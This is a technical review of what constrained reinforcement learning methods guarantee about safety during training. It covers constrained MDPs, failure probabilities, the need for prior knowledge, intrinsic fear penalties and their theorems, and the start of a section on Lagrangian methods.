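# What constrained reinforcement learning methods guarantee about safety during training

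## What a guarantee of safety during training can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training repeatedly runs a policy, records what happens and adjusts the policy to increase the reward. This produces a long series of partly trained policies, called policy iterates, each of which acts in the environment to collect data. A bad iterate wastes only computing time in a simulator, but it can cause harm when it controls real equipment. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial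 robot arm that breaks itself or hurts people nearby while it learns to assemble a product. Safe exploration is the problem of limiting such harm while the agent is still learning.

Papers on safe exploration promise "safety throughout training" or "zero constraint violation", but two papers can use the same phrase for guarantees of very different strength. Guarantees differ in what quantity they bound, which of the policies produced during training they cover, and what someone must know about the environment before training starts. They also differ in the probability with which they hold, and in whether that probability applies to one update or to all of them together.

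### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of this work shares one formal setting. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Running a policy $\pi$ in it yields a trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions, and the agent seeks a policy with a high expected return:

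$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name, adds a second signal, the cost $C$, and a limit $d$ on its expected total:

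$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big], \qquad \text{maximise } J(\pi) \text{ subject to } J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Some papers drop the discount and sum over an episode, a run of fixed or limited length after which the environment resets. A policy with $J_C(\pi) \le d$ is feasible, and a policy above the limit is a violation. A failure, by contrast, is a single harmful event, such as a crash. Linear programming finds the best feasible policy when the agent knows a finite CMDP completely, but the problem becomes harder when the agent has to learn the transition probabilities by acting.

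The algorithms also use three other quantities. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ starting from state $s$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. The cost value $V_C^\pi$, cost action value $Q_C^\pi$ and cost advantage $A_C^\pi$ are defined in the same way, with cost in place of reward. If $A_C^\pi(s,a) = 0.2$, then taking $a$ once in $s$, instead of acting as $\pi$ would, adds 0.2 to the expected future cost.

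### What does the guarantee bound?

A CMDP limits the average cost, so individual episodes can still fail. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets the cost to 1 when the agent fails, which ends the episode, and to 0 otherwise. The undiscounted cost of an episode is then 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of failure per episode, and $d$ is the largest failure probability allowed. Suppose that $d = 0.03$ and that every policy used over 10,000 episodes has exactly this failure probability. The constraint is never violated, yet the expected number of failures is 0.03 × 10,000 = 300. If the episodes are independent, the count will very probably lie between 250 and 350, and the chance of completing the first 100 episodes without a failure is about 5%. Keeping the expected number of failures in 10,000 episodes below one requires $d$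 below 0.0001.

When costs can accumulate within an episode, safety also depends on how they are distributed across episodes. An average cost of 1 per episode can mean a cost of 1 in every episode, or a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. Both meet a limit of $d = 1$, but if a cost of 1 represents a scratch and 100 a wrecked vehicle, few owners would consider them equally safe.

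This spread can appear even in an optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two actions. Moving left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, while moving right ends the episode. Under an expected-damage limit $d$, the paper's optimal policy moves left with probability $d/(1+d)$ at every step. For $d = 5$ that probability is 5/6, and the total damage averages 5 but exceeds 5 in a third of episodes and reaches 20 or more in about one in forty. A policy that moves left exactly five times and then right earns the same average reward and never exceeds 5 units of damage, but it has to keep count of the damage so far. Castellano and colleagues use the example to prove that policies that look only at the current state are not enough when the limit must hold with certainty.

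Averaging over the steps of an episode also hides danger. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, point out that many low-cost steps can offset a huge cost at one step. They add up only the amount by which each step's cost exceeds a threshold, so steps below the threshold cannot offset a violation.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven commonly used constraints. The table gives five representative forms without discounting, where $C_t$ is the cost at step $t$.

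| What the constraint limits | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t C_t] \le d$ | Rare episodes of very high cost |
| Probability of failure | $\mathbb{P}(\text{any unsafe state in the episode}) \le d$ | Failure in a share $d$ of episodes |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[C_t] \le d_t$ for every $t$ | A high cost at any step, if it is rare enough |
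| Total cost, with certainty | $\mathbb{P}(\sum_t C_t \le d) = 1$ | Cost up to $d$ in every episode |
| Cost at each step, with certainty | $\mathbb{P}(C_t \le d_t) = 1$ for every $t$ | Cost up to $d_t$ at every step |

Some of these guarantees imply others. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is at most the expected number of unsafe states visited, so a limit on the expected count also limits the probability of failure. The converse does not hold, because a policy that becomes unsafe in 1% of episodes and then stays unsafe for 100 steps has a failure probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 1.

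Discounting can make the cost understate the probability of failure. If a policy fails only at step 100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, each failure adds 0.37 rather than 1 to the discounted cost, so a discounted limit of 0.03 allows a true failure probability of 0.08. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a suitably constructed cost, a discounted constraint over $T$ steps enforces a failure limit $d$ up to an error of order $dT(1-\gamma)$, which disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A tighter cost constraint removes the error for any $\gamma$ but makes the agent more cautious than the failure limit requires.

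### Which policy does it cover?

Some guarantees concern only the last iterate, the policy left when training stops. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports zero violations in its experiments once the policy had converged. This result does not cover the earlier policies that gathered the data.

Other guarantees concern a mixture policy, which picks one of the stored iterates at random and follows it for an episode. Its expected cost is the average over the iterates. If half of them have expected cost 0 and half have expected cost $2d$, the mixture is exactly at the limit and is feasible, although half of the training episodes ran a policy at twice the limit. This is plausible because the iterates of Lagrangian methods, which raise and lower a penalty on cost during training, tend to swing around the limit.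 Totals over a training run can also hide violations in individual episodes. For one of its two results, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measures violation by summing $J_C(\pi_k) - d$ over all episodes and only then replacing a negative total with zero, so episodes with expected cost below the limit offset those above it.

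Safe exploration requires every policy $\pi_k$ that acts during training to satisfy $J_C(\pi_k) \le d$. Achiam and colleagues present constrained policy optimization (CPO) as the first policy search algorithm for CMDPs to guarantee constraint satisfaction throughout training for arbitrary policy classes. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues record whether theory guarantees each algorithm's safety during training, after convergence or both, and they credit CPO with neither guarantee. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the theorem behind CPO bounds the cost of each new policy by $d$ plus a positive term, rather than by $d$ itself. They also find that algorithms with guarantees during training usually rely on constraints at every step, while those based on total cost usually aim for safety after convergence.

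Even a bound on every iterate may not cover the agent's behavior, because the agent does not always execute the iterate alone. In the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the agent draws an action from the current policy, and discards it and draws again if a learned safety critic estimates that its risk is above a threshold. The executed policy is therefore the iterate combined with this filter. A shield also changes the executed policy, by blocking unsafe actions before the agent takes them, but its guarantee applies to the executed actions and holds for any iterate, provided the model the shield uses is correct.

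### With what probability, and for how many updates?

An algorithm that estimates costs from finite samples can be unlucky, so its guarantee carries an error probability $\omega$. For their algorithm with zero violation, Liu and colleagues require a single statement to cover the whole run of $K$ episodes:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(J_C(\pi_k) \le d \text{ for all } k = 1, \dots, K\big) \ge 1 - \omega$$

Bharadhwaj and colleagues attach the probability $1 - \omega$ to each policy update instead. The difference is large over a long run. With $\omega = 0.01$ and 1,000 updates, the error probabilities add up to 10, which is useless as a bound on a probability. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 1,000 bounds hold would be about 0.00004. To keep this sum at 0.05 over the whole run, each update needs $\omega = 0.00005$. Being this strict need not widen the confidence intervals much. In the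 algorithm of Liu and colleagues, their width grows only with the square root of $\log K$.

The parameter $\omega$ is the chance that the estimates are unsound, whereas $d$ is the harm that the constraint allows even when they are sound. Liu and colleagues use "zero constraint violation" to mean that, with probability $1 - \omega$, every policy in the run has an expected cost within the limit. If the cost counts failures and $d = 0.03$, the 10,000 episodes with 300 expected failures count as a run with zero violations.

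### Why zero failures requires prior knowledge

Without prior knowledge, no learner can guarantee $d = 0$. Two environments can be identical except that, in some state $s$, action $b$ leads to high reward in one and to catastrophe in the other. Until the agent takes $b$ in $s$, its observations have the same distribution in both environments, so the probability $p$ that it ever takes $b$ in $s$ is also the same. If $p$ is positive, the agent fails with probability $p$ in the dangerous environment. If $p$ is zero, the agent is safe from $b$ but never finds the reward in the harmless environment.

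To avoid $b$, the agent also needs another action that it knows to be safe. An agent with no prior knowledge has no such action. If it can choose among $n$ actions at the start, it must take some action with probability at least $1/n$, and there is an environment in which only that action is catastrophic. The agent cannot rule out this environment beforehand by collecting more data, because the only observation that would distinguish it from the others is the catastrophe itself.

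*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning acknowledge the same limit in their own settings. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that zero failures are impossible for an agent that learns purely online from a binary failure signal, and Xiong and colleagues state that zero violation is impossible for an agent that knows nothing at the start. Anyone who rules out the dangerous environment in advance is using prior knowledge, even if such environments are rare in practice.

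*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) extends the worry from a single choice to a lifetime of exploration. Its main theorem covers agents whose performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, since any behaviour it neglects might be the best one in some environment. The theorem states that, unless the true environment offers a way to get near-maximal reward forever, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too limited to destroy itself. The theorem does not apply to agents that settle for less than eventual optimality. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that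 the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

Without a known safe action, a learner can at best make harm rarer over time. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues initially treats every state as safe and corrects this from experience. In an environment with $S$ states, its total excess cost over a long run of $T$ steps grows roughly as $\sqrt{ST}$, and their lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this dependence in general. A run 100 times as long therefore has about ten times the total excess cost, so the average excess per step falls to about a tenth.

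### What prior knowledge can consist of

The most direct form of prior knowledge is a model of the environment, which lets the agent compute the consequences of an action before taking it. A partial model also helps. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), the agent knows which state each action leads to but has to learn which states are safe. Other methods start with a list of unsafe states or a function that determines whether a given state is safe.

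Assuming a safe starting policy is less demanding, since no one needs to know why the policy is safe. Liu and colleagues show that if the agent is given a policy whose expected cost $c^0$ is strictly below $d$, it can run that policy until its estimates are good enough to certify others, and it achieves zero violation with high probability. If the agent is told only that such a policy exists and what its expected cost is, the guarantee is weaker, and total violation stays bounded however long training lasts. Their bound on the reward lost during learning grows as $1/(d - c^0)$, so a barely safe starting policy slows learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also uses a safe policy as a backup, and the agent switches to it when uncertainty about the dynamics makes its own next action look unsafe. Control theorists often assume a safe region instead. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control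 with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the agent starts inside a known safe set and enlarges it as data narrow the range of possible dynamics.

Earlier data or a simulator can supply an approximate model, but someone then has to bound its error. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) call safety generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, and they assume such a bound. They also assume that at least one policy stays below the limit by a margin under all the dynamics the bound allows.

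Outside help can replace some of this knowledge. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the agent can become self-sufficient while its risk approaches the mentor's.

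Nearly all these methods also assume regularity, meaning that similar situations have similar consequences. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the safety measure changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Suppose that a rover must stay where the measure is at least 3, that the measure is 5 at its current position, and that $L$ is 1 per metre. Every point within 2 metres is then safe, and the rover can certify those points without visiting them. This reasoning requires a safe starting point, and the value of $L$ is itself an assumption. If the measure can actually change by 2 per metre, a point that the rover has certified 2 metres away may have a value of 1, and the rover will discover that the point is unsafe by driving there.

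## Fear penalties: theorems about reward, none about safety in training

Fear penalties need less prior knowledge than most methods for safe exploration. They require a way to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened, but not a model of the environment, a safe region or a safe starting policy. The agent learns a fear model from past catastrophes, a classifier that estimates how likely a state is to lead to another catastrophe within a few steps. The agent then subtracts a multiple of the classifier's output from its reward. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) call this method intrinsic fear in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first posted in 2016, and prove two theorems about it. Both theorems limit how much reward the agent can lose by using the method, but not how many catastrophes happen during training.

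### Why large negative rewards did not work

Lipton and colleagues built the method to correct a fault in deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN is a neural network that estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$ of the optimal policy. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Each training update moves the estimate for a recorded step towards a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

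$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

The recorded steps come from a replay buffer, which usually holds only recent experience. As the agent improves, it has fewer catastrophes, and new records replace the old ones until the buffer contains no catastrophes. Every update still changes weights that all states share, so the estimates for dangerous states drift, and no data remain to correct them. When the estimate for a dangerous action rises above the estimate for a safe one, the agent takes the dangerous action and has another catastrophe. A table with a separate entry for every state would not have this problem, because changing one entry does not affect the others.

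A large negative reward for catastrophes does not help, because it affects learning only while the replay buffer contains records of catastrophes. Once those are gone, a reward of −1,000 has no more effect than a reward of −1. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, since catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the training data. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often than others, but this did no better than the plain DQN.

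### How intrinsic fear works

The fear model $F$ is a second neural network, separate from the DQN, with an output between 0 and 1. It has its own training data in two buffers, one for danger states and one for safe states. Catastrophes are rare enough for the algorithm to keep every danger state permanently. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores the step in the replay buffer as usual.
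2. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm copies the last $k_r$ states before it into the danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into the safe buffer. The number $k_r$ is the fear radius.
3. After every step, the algorithm trains $F$ on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0.
4. It also updates the DQN, but towards a target that includes the penalty:

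$$y_t^{\text{IF}} = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1})$$

Lipton and colleagues leave out $\gamma$ when they write this target. If the step ends the episode, the target is $r_t - \lambda$. Unlike the penalty in Lagrangian methods, the fear factor $\lambda$ rises from zero to its full value over a set number of steps and then stays there.

Sampling half of each batch from the danger buffer keeps danger in the training data, but as a result $F$ does not estimate the true probability of a catastrophe. If 1% of all recorded states are danger states, a state with exactly a 1% risk is equally common in both halves of the batch, so a well-trained classifier outputs 0.5 for it. With $\lambda = 40$ and rewards of at most 1, any state where $F$ exceeds 0.025 has a negative net reward. A fear model that slightly overestimates the risk of safe states can therefore give the agent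 a negative net reward for surviving.

Collecting danger labels also requires catastrophes. With a fear radius of 5, each catastrophe yields 5 labels, so collecting 100 takes 20 catastrophes. Before the first catastrophe, the danger buffer is empty and the fear model has learned nothing about which states to avoid.

### What the two theorems bound

The theorems use a normalised return $\eta(\pi)$, which is $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected discounted return, or the long-run average reward per step when $\gamma = 1$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so $\eta$ does too. Let $\eta_F(\pi)$ be the same quantity after subtracting the fear penalty. Let $\pi^*$ be any policy that is optimal for the original reward, and $\tilde\pi$ one that is optimal for the penalised reward. The first theorem states that if $\pi^*$ visits the danger zone with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

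$$\eta(\pi^*) \ge \eta(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta_F(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

The theorem holds because the penalty lowers the return of $\pi^*$ by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, so the best penalised return is at least $\eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$, and removing the penalty can only raise the return of $\tilde\pi$. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, training on the penalised reward lowers the original return by at most 0.04. At $\varepsilon = 0.025$ the possible loss reaches 1, the whole range of $\eta$, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

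The second theorem deals with an imperfect fear model. Let $\hat F$ be the classifier that makes the fewest errors on $N$ training examples, chosen from a class with VC dimension $\mathcal{VC}$, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. The agent may also plan with a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{plan}}$ smaller than the true $\gamma$. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the average return lost by optimising against $\hat F$ instead of the perfect $F$, with the perfect fear penalty counted in the return. Then, with probability at least $1-\omega$,

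$$\mathcal{L} = O\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}\cdot\frac{\mathcal{VC} + \log(1/\omega)}{N} + \frac{\gamma - \gamma_{\text{plan}}}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}\right)$$

Lipton and colleagues say this loss vanishes as $N$ grows, but that is true only if $\gamma_{\text{plan}} = \gamma$, since the second term does not depend on $N$. The constant in the first term is also large, at least 3,200 in their proof. With $\lambda = 40$, a VC dimension of 100 and $\omega = 0.05$, the proof requires more than 100 million examples to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. The proof also assumes that the examples follow the distribution of states that the resulting policy visits. In the algorithm, the examples come from earlier policies, and half of them are danger states by design. An appendix adds an error term for the change in visited states from one fear model to the next, but not for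 the half-and-half sampling.

Both theorems compare policies that are each exactly optimal for some reward function. The policies the agent follows during training are not optimal for any of these reward functions, so neither theorem applies when the agent has its catastrophes.

### What the first proof implies about the final policy

Lipton and colleagues do not state how often $\tilde\pi$ enters the danger zone, but a bound follows from the reasoning in their first proof. This is a deduction and not one of their results. It assumes that the fear model is perfect, with output 1 in danger states and 0 elsewhere, that the optimisation is exact, and that some policy $\pi_0$ never enters the danger zone. Write $\rho(\pi)$ for the share of time that $\pi$ spends in danger states, weighted over time in the same way as $\eta$. The penalised return is then $\eta(\pi) - \lambda\rho(\pi)$. Since $\tilde\pi$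 maximises it, $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi_0$, which pays no penalty:

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) - \lambda\rho(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi_0) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{\eta(\tilde\pi) - \eta(\pi_0)}{\lambda} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

For $\lambda = 40$, the policy spends at most 0.025 of its time in danger states. For $\lambda = 0.5$, the bound is 2, which rules nothing out because a share of time cannot exceed 1. Even under the 0.025 bound, a policy can have a catastrophe every 200 steps if five danger states precede each catastrophe and the environment then restarts.

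The bound is tighter when the safe policy gives up little reward. If it earns only 0.1 less than $\tilde\pi$, the bound on the share falls to 0.0025 for $\lambda = 40$, and to 0.2 even for $\lambda = 0.5$.

Lipton and colleagues assume that an *optimal* policy rarely visits danger states, which is a stronger assumption than that a safe policy exists. Substituting $\pi^*$ for $\pi_0$ gives $\eta(\tilde\pi) - \lambda\rho(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\rho(\pi^*)$. Since $\eta(\tilde\pi)$ cannot exceed $\eta(\pi^*)$, $\rho(\tilde\pi) \le \rho(\pi^*)$ for every positive $\lambda$. So if some optimal policy avoids danger entirely, $\tilde\pi$ does as well. But in that case the original reward already favoured a safe policy, and the penalty mainly helps the agent find and keep it. Where the reward favours danger and a penalty is most needed, only the weaker bound of $1/\lambda$ is useful.

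### Catastrophes in the experiments

Lipton and colleagues designed a small game, Adventure Seeker, to expose the forgetting problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right at each turn, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, so it is highest near 1, but a player who passes 1 falls off and the episode ends. Passing 0 at the bottom is also fatal. A good policy moves right below some threshold and left above it. A plain DQN quickly learns such a policy, but with further training it collapses into always moving right. With a fear radius of 5 and $\lambda = 40$, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Since a run ends with a fall, an agent may have died a dozen or so times before it stopped.

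In Cart-Pole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, the result depended on the fear radius. With a short radius, the agent survived for millions of steps in some runs but had many catastrophes in others. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a non-zero output only for the five moves before a catastrophe, when it was already too late to save the pole. In the better runs, its output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which may have given the agent a gradual warning. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20 after watching agents fail in a simulator. The same failures would cause harm on real equipment.

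Lipton and colleagues also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and $\lambda = 0.5$. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher than the plain DQN and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the plain DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward rose but the catastrophe rate stayed similar. They suggest that the agent may have found a way to trade lives for points. The theory doesn't rule this out, since $1/\lambda$ is 2 and an optimal Seaquest player may well spend much of its time near danger.

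### How large does a fixed penalty have to be?

The same trade-off arises for any fixed penalty on accidents, with or without a fear model. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) analyses a car that receives $-r$ for an episode with an accident and between −1 and 1 for any other episode. Accidents with probability $p$ lower the expected reward by $pr$. When $pr$ is small, reckless overtaking can increase the expected reward, because the reward for completing more manoeuvres outweighs the penalty for rare accidents. Keeping the accident probability to $p$ therefore requires $r$ to be much larger than $1/p$, the same relation as in the $1/\lambda$ deduction.

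Such a penalty makes learning very hard. The variance of the return grows roughly as $pr^2$. For $p = 10^{-9}$ and $r = 10^9$, that is about a billion, so estimating the average return of a single policy to within 0.1 would take around 100 billion episodes. The agent would also need a billion episodes, on average, to see one accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the reward. In their design, the learned part of the policy chooses goals such as speed and lane position, and a planner that does not learn computes a trajectory under hard safety constraints.

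A much smaller penalty is enough when unsafe actions lead to failure soon and with certainty. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider deterministic environments in which an engineer has listed the states that count as violations. They assume that once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within $H^*$ steps, as when a car is already too close to a pedestrian to brake. After a violation the agent receives $-C$ at every step for ever. Thomas and colleagues prove that an optimal policy always takes safe actions if

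$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H^* = 10$, any $C$ above 0.106 is enough, equivalent to a one-off penalty of about 11. With $H^* = 100$, the one-off penalty rises to about 173, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a distant failure relative to the reward the agent collects before it.

This lemma covers only an optimal policy in a known environment, but Thomas and colleagues also prove a theorem for a learned model. Their model predicts a set of possible next states, and they assume that the true next state is always in the set. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set. In any state where some action has a worst-case value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action the agent prefers is safe. Unlike intrinsic fear, this theorem gives a condition that the agent can check while it is still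 learning.

The algorithm used in the experiments departs from the theorem in several ways. It averages over an ensemble of models instead of taking the worst case, because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. Nothing ensures that the ensemble's predictions include the true next state, and a random policy collects the first data. In simulated robot tasks, the algorithm had fewer violations than several model-free methods and earned competitive reward, but the theorem does not explain this result.

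*ROSARL* (2023) derives the smallest penalty with which an optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states, and gives an algorithm that estimates this penalty during training. A smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and a larger one can slow learning. The proof again concerns the learned optimum, not the policies that come before it.

A penalty can protect the intermediate policies if it accounts for the agent's uncertainty. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) increases the estimated cost of each action by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. For finite problems, it proves that, with probability at least $1-\omega$, every policy that meets the constraint with these increased costs during $K$ episodes of training also meets the real constraint.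 A fear model's penalty has no such adjustment, although it is least reliable at the start of training, when the agent has seen few catastrophes.

### Fear learned from examples

Intrinsic fear needs the agent's own catastrophes as training data. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) replace these catastrophes with examples supplied in advance. Their test environment, Sidewalk, is a simulated pavement where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Walking into the street ends the episode without negative reward, so an ordinary agent gets no signal that it has died.

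They prepared 38 short sequences that approach the street and 38 that do not, each three actions long, and trained a neural network with an external memory to tell them apart. During reinforcement learning, the agent receives a penalty when the similarity between its last few observations and the dangerous examples exceeds a threshold. The paper contains no safety theorem, and its evidence is the average length of episodes, which are capped at 150 steps. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with 26 examples. Both papers use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training neural-network policies.

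| Penalty added to PPO | Average steps, 2025 (1,000 episodes) | Average steps, 2026 (last 200 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 117 |
| Earlier fear penalty, no threshold | 61 | 44 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | 131 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | 140 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | 100 |

Each figure is an average over five runs. At the middle threshold, the agent survived longer than plain PPO in both papers, and the 2026 paper reports that the difference is statistically significant. At 0.95, the 2026 average does not show that one or two of the five runs failed badly while the others succeeded.

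These lengths also show that the agents kept dying. An average of 135 steps out of 150 means that at least 97 of the 1,000 episodes ended early, even if each of those ended immediately. Agents at this threshold found the goal in only a few episodes, so almost all the early endings were deaths. Plain PPO must have had at least 230 early endings. The examples therefore reduced deaths during training but didn't eliminate them.

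The penalty without a threshold, from earlier work by the same group, more than halved survival in the 2026 test, and Sanchez and colleagues call it "actively harmful". It was meant to discourage death, but it penalized the agent at every step, so the agent could lose less by dying early. In the 2025 results the agent lost about 0.49 per step, so it would lose 73 over a full episode of 150 steps but only 5 if it walked into the street after 10 steps. Intrinsic fear offers some protection because a catastrophe subtracts a further $\lambda$, but a fear model with high outputs in safe states could still produce the same incentive.

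A threshold does not always remove the problem. In the 2026 paper's modified version of CarRacing, a driving game, touching the grass ended the episode. A penalty for approaching the edge reduced survival from 33 steps to 18 at the 0.60 threshold. Rewarding the agent for resembling examples of driving in the centre of the lane raised survival to between 81 and 88 steps, depending on the threshold.

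### Fear in driving agents

*Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to simulated traffic, with a design modelled on the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats. Its fear signal combines anticipated harm with uncertainty. According to *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), one agent maximises reward while keeping its total fear below a limit, and an adversary tries to maximise that fear. This limit resembles the constraint in a CMDP, but it bounds real collisions only as well as the fear signal predicts them. Rong and colleagues object that the signal depends on the current state and not on the action the car is about to take, so two similar traffic scenes can produce the same fear even when they require different responses.

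He and colleagues report fewer safety violations than other driving agents and performance comparable to that of 30 certified human drivers. Their university, NTU (2024), adds in a summary that the agent avoided collisions better than the human drivers when another vehicle suddenly cut in. These results measure driving performance and set no limit on how many collisions the agent has while it learns.

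In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the agent of He and colleagues with their own, SAGE. SAGE predicts the near future with a learned model and computes fear from the predicted cost and the model's uncertainty. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over the controls, and the agent later learns from what the expert did. The threshold drops in unfamiliar situations, so the expert intervenes sooner. The test used 100 recorded traffic scenarios that the agents had not trained on, altered to make the other vehicles more dangerous. SAGE collided in 13.2% of them, the agent of He and colleagues in 29.0%, and two standard algorithms without a fear signal in 43.8% and 46.6%.

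One of their experiments does measure safety during training. The agents learned one route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to another. After the switch, collisions and red-light violations rose for both the standard agent and He and colleagues' agent. SAGE deteriorated less and recovered faster.

The mathematics behind SAGE concerns how the agent values trajectories. Hu and colleagues show that the value of a fixed policy remains well defined after adding the fear term, and they extend the formula of Thomas and colleagues to find a penalty that ranks every trajectory ending in a violation below every safe one. The second derivation appears to have a gap, because it subtracts the fear term once per trajectory, whereas their value function subtracts it at every step. Over a long trajectory, the total subtracted can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large as the derivation assumes, or 100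 times for $\gamma = 0.99$, so the stated penalty may be too small. Even a correct ranking would not limit collisions before the agent has learned it. Until then, SAGE relies on its expert, which in the experiments on new routes and recorded traffic was a policy that Hu and colleagues had trained with standard reinforcement learning, without SAGE's protection.

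## Lagrangian methods: limits met on average and at convergence

A fixed penalty on cost works only if someone chooses a suitable size for it before training starts. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the cost limit and lowering it while the agent stays below. They don't need a model of the environment or a safe starting policy. Their standard theorem bounds the average cost of all the policies that training produces. Newer theorems bound the cost of the final policy, or the number of policies that exceed the limit by a given amount. None of these theorems guarantees that every policy during training stays within the limit.

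### The Lagrangian and the two updates

The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one number, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ on the excess cost:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

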